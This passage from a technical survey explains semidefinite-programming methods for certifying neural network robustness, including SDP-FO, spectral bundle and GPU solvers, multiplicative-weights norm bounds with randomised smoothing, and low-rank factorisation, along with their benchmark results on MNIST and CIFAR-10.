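The solver starts at λ = 0, as the hand calculation did. H is zero there for a linear objective, and the best κ has κᵢ = |gᵢ| for each activation and κ₀ equal to their sum. The resulting bound, c + |g₁| + … + |g_N|, is the exact maximum of the linear objective over the box.

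The entries κ₁, …, κ_N are unnecessary at the optimum because they belong to a redundant constraint. In the example, a multiplier s = ¼ on (z + 1)(z − 1) ≤ 0 can replace the ½ in κ without changing the bound. But these entries help a great deal during the optimisation. Without them, any positive eigenvalue of H makes the smallest eigenvalue negative, and the repair multiplies that eigenvalue by half the matrix size. Suppose the objective has a coefficient of 1 on each of 100 neurons in a network with 10,000 activations. The starting bound is then 100 above c with the best κ, but about 50,000 above c with κ = 0. Dathathri and colleagues kept κ for the early steps and sometimes penalised it or fixed κ₁, …, κ_N at zero later, which occasionally improved the final bound.

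The optimisation also needed adaptive step sizes, which Adam and RMSProp provide by scaling each multiplier's step according to its recent gradients. On one fully connected network, the gradients for the multipliers on x(x − z) ≤ 0 were around 1,000, while the multipliers ended up around 0.01. Cutting the step size for these multipliers by a factor of ten made the optimisation much more stable. The convolutional networks did not need that adjustment but needed more steps, up to 60,000 on MNIST and 150,000 on CIFAR-10, compared with 15,000 for the fully connected networks.

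The code is public. Its documentation, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, describes another option, which replaces the smallest eigenvalue with a smooth average over several eigenvalues because the smallest one has kinks where two eigenvalues cross.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used 500 test images per network. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. "Adv" marks training against attacks, and "Mix" marks training on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked images. The suffix "-4" means the training attacks were about twice as large as the test attacks. The fully connected networks (MLP) have about 1,000 activations each. The last three columns are percentages of images.

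| Network | Dataset and ε | Linear relaxation | SDP-FO | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 26.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| MLP-Adv-B | MNIST, 0.1 | 33.2 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.8 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.8 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.2 | 32.8 | 64.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 62.0 |

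CNN-A-Adv shows the largest improvement. The linear relaxation certified 2 of the 500 MNIST images, and SDP-FO certified 439.

MLP-Adv-B comes from Salman and colleagues. Its attack bound nearly matches that of the network on which they certified 38.4 per cent by solving the triangle relaxation exactly. SDP-FO's 79.2 per cent is far above that convex relaxation barrier, and also above the 65.6 per cent that Salman and colleagues' exact solver reached with a one-hour limit. Dathathri and colleagues list 34.4 per cent for the exact solver on this network. That is 100 minus 65.6, so they probably copied an error rate into a column of accuracies.

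SDP-FO's advantage over linear relaxations depends on how the network was trained. On another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv-4, the linear relaxation certified 38.9 per cent of images and SDP-FO 40.0 per cent. Training with larger attacks made networks easier to verify at the smaller test size but reduced their accuracy on unaltered images, from 74.2 to 67.8 per cent for CNN-A-Mix. Larger test perturbations left more images undecided. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4 per cent of 100 images on a CNN-A network with an attack bound of 80.0 per cent.

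The longest runs took about 15 minutes on the fully connected networks and 3 hours on the convolutional ones, using one P100 GPU. On small networks, SDP-FO is not much faster than an interior-point solver, which takes 25 minutes, so its main advantage is that it can handle larger networks. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that the 3-hour limit is for a single wrong class and puts the computation for 200 images at 5,400 GPU hours.

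### A quadratic property of a generative model

SDP-FO accepts any quadratic objective. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on a variational autoencoder for MNIST. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that list. The researchers let each number move by up to a chosen multiple of its standard deviation and asked whether the squared distance between the original image and the reconstruction could exceed 40.97, the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label.

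The decoder has about 10,000 activations. On 100 images, the share that SDP-FO verified stayed close to the attack bound for changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations. SDP-FO still verified half the images at about 0.5 standard deviations, whereas interval arithmetic fell to half at about 0.01. Interval arithmetic is a weak baseline, and it is weaker still here because it bounds each pixel separately before adding up the squared errors. Linear and mixed-integer solvers would first have to replace the squared distance with something linear. SDP-FO took up to 7 hours per problem.

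### How much of the gap comes from the solver

SDP-FO's verified accuracy on CNN-B-Adv is 32.8 per cent, 31 percentage points below the attack bound. Dathathri and colleagues reported that the gap widened on larger networks in preliminary tests, and concluded that progress would need a better formulation or optimiser.

On small networks, the formulation matters more than the solver. In the earlier ten-image comparison with an interior-point solver, the solver gap was about an eighth of the distance between the relaxation's optimum and the attack's value. Much of the looseness came from the layer bounds. With the same solver, replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN bounds on MLP-Adv raised verified accuracy from 83.0 to 91.2 per cent.

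A peer reviewer of the paper by Dathathri and colleagues asked why SDP-FO certified 5 points more than the interior-point method on the MLP-SDP network if both solved the same relaxation, and doubted that different test images could explain it. An approximate solver cannot certify more than an exact one on the same relaxation. Tighter layer bounds probably explain the difference, since according to the published version they nearly closed the gap to the attack bound on this network too.

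Later verifiers have shown that many of the images SDP-FO missed on CNN-B-Adv are robust. *Beta-CROWN* used branch and bound to certify 46.5 per cent of 200 images, where the attack bound was 65.0 per cent. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) certified about 9 points more than α,β-CROWN by treating a few chosen ReLUs exactly and using triangle relaxations for the rest. The image samples differ, but together these results suggest that more than 20 of the 31 points SDP-FO missed correspond to robust images.

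They do not settle whether the relaxation or the solver missed those images, because neither method solves the semidefinite program. An interior-point solver cannot supply its exact optimum for a network of this size either. There are reasons to think that the solver's share is larger here than on the small networks:

- The penalty from the eigenvalue repair grows with the network. With 20,000 activations, the smallest eigenvalue must be above −0.00001 to keep it below 0.1.
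- *Beta-CROWN* notes that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging.
- Deeper networks can make the dual harder to solve. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that their relaxations lose strict feasibility, meaning that no positive definite matrix satisfies all the constraints. This makes interior-point solvers numerically unstable. Without strict feasibility the dual may also have no optimal point, so the multipliers may have to grow without limit to approach the best bound, which would slow a subgradient method as well.

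The last reason may matter little for CNN-B-Adv, because it has only four layers. The relaxation probably loosens too, because the layer bounds widen as networks grow. We therefore can't apply the evidence from the small network to CNN-B-Adv, and we can't infer much from SDP-FO's result alone about how well the semidefinite relaxation would do there if solved exactly.

### The spectral bundle method and its successors

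Optimisation researchers had used the eigenvalue formulation for two decades before SDP-FO. Helmberg, Overton and Rendl (2014), in *The spectral bundle method with second-order information*, trace the spectral bundle method to a paper that Helmberg and Rendl published in 2000. For the standard semidefinite program, it minimises

b₁y₁ + … + b_my_m + α · max(0, largest eigenvalue of C − y₁A₁ − … − y_mA_m).

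This problem has the same optimal value as the constrained dual if α is large enough. According to *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods* (2020), any α above the trace of every optimal primal matrix is sufficient, although the original method required all feasible matrices to have the same trace. In SDP-FO, the bounds on the activations limit the trace to N + 1, which explains the factor in the repair term.

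The reviewer who questioned the 5-point difference also questioned the novelty of SDP-FO, citing first-order semidefinite solvers from as early as 2002, and asked for a comparison with existing solvers. The published paper acknowledges that it builds on the work of Helmberg and Rendl. Its additions are the use of the network's own forward and backward passes to do the matrix arithmetic, and the multipliers κ that smooth the early steps. It leaves the more advanced first-order methods to future work.

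Each subgradient step in SDP-FO uses the latest eigenvector and then discards it, whereas a bundle method keeps several and uses them to build a simplified model of f that never exceeds f. Each step of the bundle method minimises this model plus a penalty for moving far from the current point. *Heuristic Bundle Upper Bound Based Polyhedral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2025) explains that, with r eigenvectors in the bundle, the model involves a semidefinite program with an r × r matrix, which an interior-point solver handles quickly when r is small.

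Liao, Ding and Zheng (2023), in *An Overview and Comparison of Spectral Bundle Methods*, describe conditions under which the error of these methods shrinks by a constant factor per step, provided r is at least the rank of the primal solutions. Subgradient methods generally converge much more slowly. Spectral bundle methods would therefore suit verification problems with low-rank solutions, although they need extra memory for the bundle.

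*Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming with Spectral Bundling and Sketching* (2023) adds warm starts, which reuse the solution of a similar program. This could suit certification, which requires solving many similar programs. In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues were still proposing a conic bundle method as a next step for their verifier.

### Solvers for graphics processors

General-purpose semidefinite solvers now also run on graphics processors. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes cuLoRADS, which solved certain programs with matrices of 170 million rows within minutes. It stores a thin factor of the matrix instead of the full matrix, so it depends on the problem having a low-rank solution. *cuHALLaR* (2025) presents another low-rank solver, written in Julia, that mainly multiplies sparse matrices by vectors.

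Another family of solvers uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates between gradient steps on the primal and the dual. It is a leading method for very large linear programs. For semidefinite programs, each iteration must also project the matrix onto the nearest positive semidefinite one, and an exact projection takes a full eigenvalue decomposition. *Inexact PDHG for Large-Scale Semidefinite Programming* (2026) approximates this projection with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm and does not assume a low-rank solution. It also describes a 2024 method that uses only about log(n) eigenvectors for a matrix with n rows, or roughly nine when n is 10,000.

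No published work appears to test these solvers on neural network certification. The largest problems they have solved are a poor guide to how they would perform on it, because verification programs have several inequalities per neuron and dense links between layers. A low-rank solver's primal value is also not a certificate, so a verifier would still have to extract multipliers and adjust them to get a valid dual bound.

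Verification researchers in 2026 still mostly used slower solvers or solved much smaller programs. Boyer and colleagues used MOSEK and described GPU solvers as just emerging. *A One-Factorization Predictor-Corrector Long-Step Arc-Search Method and a Curvature-Amplified Variant* (2026) tested a new interior-point method on 36 verification programs whose main matrices had only 65 to 129 rows. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that the full semidefinite relaxation took an average of 329 minutes per image on one MNIST-sized benchmark network.

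*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) presents a first-order solver in Rust. The developers wrote it by hand and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generate a machine-checked proof that each linear algebra routine is correct. The proof does not cover convergence, but a certificate doesn't require convergence.

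## A multiplicative-weights solver with a proven running time

A user can stop SDP-FO at any time and still have a valid bound, but only experiments show how far that bound is from the relaxation's optimum. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved limits on both the error and the running time of a first-order solver for certification. Its semidefinite program has a narrower task than SDP-FO's, because it only bounds a norm of one matrix. A statistical technique called randomised smoothing handles the network.

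### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has changed every coordinate of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how robust g is in the l2 norm. If f outputs class A on noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above one half, then g outputs A everywhere within distance

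R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible f. Moving the input by a vector d moves every noisy copy by d. Among all classifiers that output A with probability p at x, the one whose probability of A falls most after this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to d. That probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ), which is above one half when ‖d‖ is less than R.

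The argument holds for any f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes.

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees in the l-infinity norm. An l2 radius of R in n dimensions guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√n, because the corners of an l-infinity box are √n times as far from its centre as its faces are. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an l2 radius of 0.5 shrinks to an l-infinity radius of 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. Awasthi and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing cannot avoid this loss in the worst case, so they look for structure in real images that would reduce it.

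### Dividing by a matrix norm

Real images lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Let Π be the matrix that projects an image x onto such an r-dimensional subspace, and suppose the classifier uses only Πx. If an attacker adds z to the image, only Πz affects the output. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore covers z whenever the length of Πz is at most R.

The largest length that Πz can have when every coordinate of z is between −1 and 1 is the norm of Π from l-infinity to l2, written ‖Π‖∞→2. The classifier's certified l-infinity radius is therefore

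R / ‖Π‖∞→2.

This norm lies between √r and √n, depending on the subspace. The projection onto a single coordinate has norm 1, while the projection onto the line where all coordinates are equal has norm √n, because the corner (1, …, 1) of the box lies on that line and has length √n.

This second example shows that, in the pixel basis, a projection gives no gain if it preserves uniform changes in brightness, and a good image projection nearly preserves them. Awasthi and colleagues instead measure changes in the basis of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. In that basis, uniform brightness is a single coefficient.

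### One eigenvector per step

It is NP-hard to compute the norm exactly. For a general matrix P, the square of ‖P‖∞→2 is the maximum of xᵀMx over inputs with every |xᵢ| ≤ 1, where M = PᵀP. (For a projection, M is Π itself.) The semidefinite relaxation is the one from the earlier two-variable example, with n variables:

maximise Tr(MX) subject to Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, n, with X positive semidefinite.

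The solver gives each constraint a positive weight αᵢ and keeps the sum of the weights equal to n. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding them up gives

α₁X₁₁ + … + αₙXₙₙ ≤ n.

Every feasible X satisfies this combined constraint, so maximising Tr(MX) subject to it alone gives an upper bound on the relaxation's optimum. A single eigenvalue computation solves this easier problem. Each iteration has four steps:

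1. The solver computes the largest eigenvalue λ, and its unit eigenvector u, of the matrix with entries Mᵢⱼ/√(αᵢαⱼ).
2. It records the bound nλ if this is the lowest so far. The corresponding dual point is y = λα, which is always feasible.
3. It sets vᵢ = uᵢ√(n/αᵢ). The matrix vvᵀ attains the bound, and its diagonal entries vᵢ² show which of the original constraints it violates.
4. It multiplies each αᵢ by exp(η(vᵢ² − 1)), where η is the step size, and rescales the weights so that they again sum to n.

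Violating a constraint increases its weight, so violating it again in the next iteration carries a larger penalty. Methods that adjust weights by multiplying them by a factor are called multiplicative-weights methods.

The earlier matrix M, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), equals PᵀP when P has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Starting from equal weights with η = 0.45, the solver finishes after one update:

| Weights α | Bound nλ | Dual point λα | Diagonal of vvᵀ |
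|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5.236 | (2.618, 2.618) | (1.447, 0.553) |
| (1.2, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |

Equal weights give the same bound as the earlier equal eigenvalue shift. The first constraint is violated by 0.447 and the second has 0.447 to spare, so the update multiplies the weights by about 1.22 and 0.82. After rescaling, the weights round to 1.2 and 0.8. At 1.2 and 0.8, the bound equals the true maximum, 5, so the norm of P is √5.

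### The running-time theorem

Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for any accuracy δ, O(n log n / δ³) iterations bring the bound within a factor of 1 + δ of the relaxation's optimum. Each iteration takes about m/δ time, where m is the number of nonzero entries in M. The theorem requires the diagonal entries of M to be nonnegative.

In the proof, the weighted violations αᵢ(vᵢ² − 1) sum to zero at every step because u has length one, so the total weight hardly grows before rescaling if the steps are small. If the solver violated a constraint by more than δ on average over T steps, that constraint's weight would grow to more than exp(ηδT). This would exceed the total weight of n once T passed log n/(ηδ), so after that many steps no average violation can be much above δ.

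Dividing the average of all the matrices vvᵀ by 1 + δ gives a feasible solution to the relaxation. Its value is the average of the bounds nλ, divided by 1 + δ, and the relaxation's optimum is at least this large. The lowest bound is no higher than the average, so it is at most 1 + δ times the optimum.

How small the steps must be depends on the width, which is the largest violation that can occur in one step. A constraint with a tiny weight could be violated by a very large amount, so the solver replaces αᵢ with (1 − δ)αᵢ + δ before each eigenvalue computation. This limits vᵢ² to n/δ. With this limit, a step size of η = δ²/n is small enough, and substituting it into log n/(ηδ) gives the iteration count in the theorem.

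The count is very pessimistic. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it is about 7 million without the hidden constant. In the small example, the prescribed step size would be 0.005, and the first update would move the weights only to about (1.002, 0.998). Awasthi and colleagues found that larger steps work well in practice, and they stop when the bound no longer improves noticeably. Larger steps may slow convergence or make the weights oscillate, but every bound remains valid.

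### Earlier multiplicative-weights solvers

The method comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers use semidefinite programs to find approximate solutions to NP-hard problems. One of these is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Its standard relaxation, due to Goemans and Williamson, also constrains only the diagonal of X. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Semidefinite Programs Arising from MAX CUT and COLORING* (Klein and Lu, 1996) showed how to solve this relaxation approximately with a sequence of eigenvector computations, in about nm time for n nodes and m edges. The analysis relies on the optimum being large compared with the trace of M, which is true for Max Cut but not in general.

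Arora, Hazan and Kale extended the approach to the general problem in *Fast Algorithms for Approximate Semidefinite Programming using the Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2005). They guess the optimum by binary search and turn the objective into one more constraint. The width of that constraint is large when the optimum is small, so they handle it with a separate inner algorithm. Their running time is about n^1.5 · m / δ^2.5, and randomly sampling the matrix entries can reduce it for some dense matrices.

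Awasthi and colleagues keep the objective out of the constraints, so the width no longer depends on the objective's value. The total time is then about nm/δ⁴. Compared with the earlier bound, this grows more slowly with n, by a factor of √n, but faster as δ shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is lower only when δ is above n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for n = 1,000.

Arora and Kale's *A Combinatorial, Primal-Dual approach to Semidefinite Programs* replaces the list of weights with a matrix. The candidate X is the exponential of a sum of symmetric matrices, so it is always positive semidefinite. At each step, a subroutine must find multipliers that satisfy one linear inequality. After enough steps, the average of these multipliers is almost dual feasible. Steurer's *Fast SDP Algorithms for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* uses this method to solve a family of problems that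 includes Max Cut, in time nearly proportional to the input size.

*An Õ(m/ε^3.5)-Cost Algorithm for Semidefinite Programs with Diagonal Constraints* (Lee and Padmanabhan, 2019) also removes the factor of n from the running time for programs with only diagonal constraints. Awasthi and colleagues rejected this algorithm because its error ε is an absolute amount, not a fraction of the optimum, and a fixed error can exceed a small norm.

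Few people use these solvers outside theory. *Non-Euclidean dual gradient ascent for entropically regularized linear and semidefinite programming* (2025) reports that the matrix version is not widely used as a general tool and that its authors know of no public implementation. The solvers' main weakness is that they are slow when high precision is needed. *Quantum speed-ups for solving semidefinite relaxations of polynomial optimization* (2025) reports that multiplicative-weights methods scale better than interior-point methods with problem size, but exponentially worse with the number of correct digits. In the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, halving δ multiplies the running time by 16. Certification can tolerate a δ of a few per cent, because the relaxation itself may be off by more than that.

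Interior-point theory is also advancing. Song and Zhang (2026), in *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, reduced the number of iterations to about √k for a program with k constraints. The standard method needs about √n iterations for an n × n matrix, so the new bound is no improvement for this program, which has n constraints.

### The π/2 factor

The running-time theorem limits the solver gap. When M is positive semidefinite, as PᵀP always is, an older theorem also limits the relaxation gap by showing that the relaxation's optimum is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the true maximum. *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (2009) credits this result to Rietz and Nesterov and notes that no smaller constant works for all matrices.

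The proof turns a solution of the relaxation into an actual input. An optimal X with ones on its diagonal has entries Xᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ for some unit vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Given a random plane through the origin, xᵢ is set to 1 or −1 according to the side on which wᵢ lies. The average of xᵢxⱼ over all planes depends only on the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ and equals (2/π) · arcsin(Xᵢⱼ).

The matrix with entries arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite, because the power series of arcsin has no negative coefficients. M is also positive semidefinite, so the average of xᵀMx is at least (2/π) · Tr(MX). At least one choice of signs gives a value no smaller than the average, which proves the theorem.

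The relaxation bounds the square of the norm, so the two theorems together give

computed bound ≤ √(π/2 · (1 + δ)) × true norm.

The factor is about 1.25 for small δ and 1.31 for δ = 0.1. With an accurate solver, the certified l-infinity radius is at least 80 per cent of the radius the exact norm would give.

A better solver cannot remove this loss in the worst case. Briët, Regev and Saket proved in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) that approximating an equivalent norm to within any better factor is NP-hard. Individual matrices can be easier, and *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) gives constants that depend on the rank of the relaxation's solution. In the two-variable example, the solution has rank one and the gap is zero.

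### Timings and certified accuracy

Awasthi and colleagues compared their solver with MOSEK on random positive semidefinite matrices, using one core of a tablet computer. Times are in seconds, averaged over five matrices.

| Matrix size n | Multiplicative weights | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 66.6 |
| 2,000 | 35.7 | 620.6 |
| 4,500 | 518.6 | 5,579.9 |

The bounds were within 0.5 per cent of MOSEK's optimum. MOSEK computes a more accurate answer, so part of the speed-up comes from stopping earlier. On a machine with a graphics processor, 200 iterations took 30 minutes for n = 20,000, but the paper does not report how close those bounds were to the optimum.

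For CIFAR-10, the researchers looked for a rank-200 projection in each of the three colour channels, using a heuristic biased toward directions that involve few DCT coefficients. The solver certified norms of 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39, which combine to 30.22 for the whole image. Dividing the l2 radius by this norm gives the l-infinity radius. Without a projection the divisor would be √3,072, or 55.42, so the projection makes the l-infinity radius 1.83 times as large for the same l2 radius.

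The bound of 30.22 is fairly tight. The combined projection has rank 600, so its norm is at least √600, or about 24.5. The bound is therefore at most 23 per cent too high, which is slightly better than the π/2 theorem guarantees.

The norm depends on the projection, not the image, so it needs to be computed only once for the whole test set, while SDP-FO has to solve a program for each wrong class of each image. At n = 1,024 per channel, even MOSEK would probably need only about a minute. The faster solver is more useful during the search for a good projection, which requires certifying a norm for every candidate, and it would also be useful for larger images.

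The projection also improved l2 certificates, because the classifier can tolerate more noise when the noise stays within the subspace. Awasthi and colleagues compared networks that certified at least 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 1. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 65 per cent with the projection and about 50 per cent for an earlier smoothing method without it. The earlier method did better at very small radii, since projecting discards some detail. The projected networks also had higher certified accuracy in the l-infinity norm on DCT coefficients, across a range of training settings on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

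These l-infinity results are measured in the DCT basis, so they are not comparable with the pixel-based ones for SDP-FO. Brightening every pixel of a 32 × 32 channel by ε changes one DCT coefficient by 32ε. An l2 radius of 1 becomes a DCT radius of 0.033, which covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.001 per pixel, while the original l2 certificate covers 0.018. Awasthi and colleagues defend the DCT basis with example images in which large changes to a few coefficients are visible even though no pixel changes by more than 0.09. These examples are a reason to care about robustness in the DCT basis, but a DCT certificate doesn't replace a pixel-based one.

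### Why the certificate is statistical

The bound on the norm has no sampling error, apart from any randomness in the eigenvalue routine. As with SDP-FO, a full eigenvalue decomposition can confirm the final bound, but here it needs to run only once per projection.

The l2 radius, however, depends on p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate p by running the network on noisy copies of the image. They use 100 copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability. They limit the chance of a false certificate to 0.1 per cent per image. Dividing the radius by a matrix norm does not change that chance.

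Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. The procedure took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to use samples to make its predictions and sometimes abstains.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to a deep network

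The running-time proof divides the average solution by 1 + δ to make it feasible. This works because each constraint only sets an upper bound on a diagonal entry. In a network's relaxation, the matrix entry for the constant 1 must equal 1, so dividing the matrix by 1 + δ violates this constraint. The general method of Arora and Kale could still handle such a program, but its iteration count would depend on a width that can grow with the network's weights.

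The π/2 theorem also fails. *Approximate kernel clustering* (2008) notes that the relaxation gap can grow like log n when M is not positive semidefinite. Network verification is harder still because certifying a network requires showing that the maximum is negative. If the true maximum is −1 and the relaxation's optimum is 0.5, no constant factor relates the two.

Later work has developed the projection more than the solver. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also smooth a classifier after projecting its input. They certify every change z for which Πz has length at most R. These changes form a cylinder that is unbounded in the directions the projection removes. They report that the cylinder's volume among valid images is many orders of magnitude larger than the volumes certified by earlier smoothing methods. They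 name a 2021 paper as the only earlier one with certified guarantees of this general kind, apparently overlooking Awasthi and colleagues. The largest l-infinity ball inside the cylinder has radius R/‖Π‖∞→2, so the multiplicative-weights solver could compute a certified l-infinity radius for their classifier too.

No published work appears to extend the solver to a network's layers. Low-rank solvers for programs with diagonal constraints have become faster in practice. *Momentum-inspired Low-Rank Coordinate Descent for Diagonally Constrained SDPs* (2021) reports speed-ups of 5 to 1,316 times over other solvers on Max Cut, but its method computes a primal solution rather than a dual bound.

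## Low-rank factorisation and the check for global optimality

A low-rank solver saves memory by never storing the matrix X. Following Burer and Monteiro, it writes X as YYᵀ, where Y has n rows but only r columns, and optimises over Y. Every matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition. With 10,000 activations and r = 5, Y has about 50,000 entries, while X has about 50 million distinct ones. However, the problem in Y is not convex, so a local optimiser may stop at a point far from the best.

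Each row of Y is a vector of r numbers that represents one neuron, and the dot products of these vectors stand in for products of neuron values. With one column, each neuron is a single number and the factorised problem is the original verification problem, so running a local optimiser on it amounts to attacking the network. With n columns, the factorisation can represent every n × n positive semidefinite matrix. Adding columns never lowers the factorised maximum, which goes from the true maximum at r = 1 to the relaxation's optimum at r = n.

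A matrix YYᵀ that satisfies the constraints is only a primal point, so the proof still has to come from the dual.

### Turning a local optimum into a proof

A symmetric variant of the earlier two-variable problem has a misleading local optimum:

maximise 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² subject to |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1.

The maximum is 6, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But an optimiser using one column can also stop at (1, −1), where the value is 2, because every small permitted change lowers the value.

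An optimiser that stops at such a point normally also returns a multiplier for each constraint. With M now the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and S = diag(y) − M as before, the multipliers satisfy SY = 0. This equation says that no small change to Y improves the objective once the constraints are priced in. Here it determines y completely:

| Local solution | Objective | Multipliers y | Smallest eigenvalue of S | y₁ + y₂ |
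|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | (1, 1) | −2 | 2, not a valid bound |
| (1, 1) | 6 | (3, 3) | 0 | 6, a valid bound |

If SY = 0, then Tr(SX) = 0, so the dual value equals the objective at X, provided that only constraints holding with equality have non-zero multipliers. If S is also positive semidefinite, the dual point is feasible, and X and y are both optimal. One eigenvalue computation can therefore prove that a local solution is the global optimum of the relaxation.

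The verifier can still get a valid bound when the test fails. Raising both multipliers by 2, as in the eigenvalue repair, turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and gives a bound of 6. The repair is exact here only because the example is so symmetric. In a large network, the repaired bound would usually be too loose.

### Adding columns when the test fails

The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue shows where to go next. At (1, −1) it is proportional to (1, 1). Suppose we give Y a second column that points in this direction, and keep each row at length one. The two variables become the vectors (cos t, sin t) and (−cos t, sin t), and the objective is

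4 − 2 cos 2t,

which climbs steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 6 at t = 90°. With a single column, x₂ has to pass through −½ on its way from −1 to 1, and with x₁ = 1 the objective drops to 1.5 there. The extra column provides a way around the dip.

The same thing happens in general. Appending a column εv to Y adds ε²vvᵀ to X. If vᵀSv is negative, this change improves the objective net of the constraint terms, so v is a direction of ascent that the narrower Y could not represent. Zhang and colleagues describe the method built on this fact, the Riemannian staircase:

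1. Run a local optimiser on a Y with r columns.
2. Form S from the multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue.
3. If that eigenvalue is not negative, stop, because YYᵀ is optimal for the relaxation.
4. Otherwise add a column, move along the eigenvector and return to step 1.

In the worst case, Y grows until it is as large as X. When the relaxation is exact, a few columns of Y should be enough, because the worst actual input gives an optimal matrix of rank one.

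Step 4 assumes that YYᵀ is not optimal if it fails the test. This is true when the dual has a solution and the multipliers are unique, because an optimal YYᵀ must then pass the test with those multipliers. A standard sufficient condition for uniqueness is that the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. For the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues cite a lemma from Chiu and Zhang (2023) that guarantees this condition when no ReLU input is zero at the solution.

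### BM-Full on a small MNIST network

That 2023 paper applied the staircase to certification, targeting networks trained against attacks. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu and colleagues later tested a version called BM-Full. It first computes the tightest layer bounds that the triangle relaxation can give, by solving separate linear programs for every neuron, and then solves the semidefinite relaxation in factorised form.

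The test used 200 MNIST images, an l2 ball of radius 1, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. BM-Full certified 53 per cent of the images, and the attack bound was 54 per cent, so at most about two images remained undecided. A linear program with the same layer bounds certified 9 per cent, so the 44-point difference comes from the relaxation. The factorised solver evidently got close enough to the relaxation's optimum to gain nearly all of the benefit.

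The test favours the semidefinite relaxation because it represents an l2 ball exactly and because the researchers had retrained the network to keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The retraining was resource-intensive, and the retrained network classified only 79 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

BM-Full took about 18 minutes per image, or roughly 60 hours for the whole test. This is not obviously faster than the 25 minutes Raghunathan and colleagues needed with an interior-point solver on networks of up to 500 hidden neurons, although the machines and constraints differ. The researchers could not run BM-Full on any of their eight other networks because it would have taken too long.

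Having fewer variables does not automatically make each step fast. Chiu and colleagues put the running time at roughly cubic in the number of ReLU inputs. This is expected when a local optimiser uses second derivatives, because at each step it must solve a system of linear equations in all the entries of Y, and dense weight matrices make that system dense. The small network has 210 ReLU inputs and logits in total, and the next smallest, a CIFAR-10 network, has 2,578. With cubic scaling, the 0.3 hours per image for the small network would become about 23 days for the CIFAR-10 network. Factorisation removes the memory problem, but a solver for larger networks also needs fast steps, such as the forward and backward passes of SDP-FO.

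### Why semidefinite solutions misrepresent a ReLU

The columns of Y also help explain where the relaxation gap comes from. The matrix YYᵀ is a sum of terms vvᵀ, one for each column v, and every column assigns a value to every neuron. If each column described a real run of the network, the solution would be an average of real runs and the relaxation would be exact. But the program can only constrain the sum over columns, so individual columns need not describe real runs.

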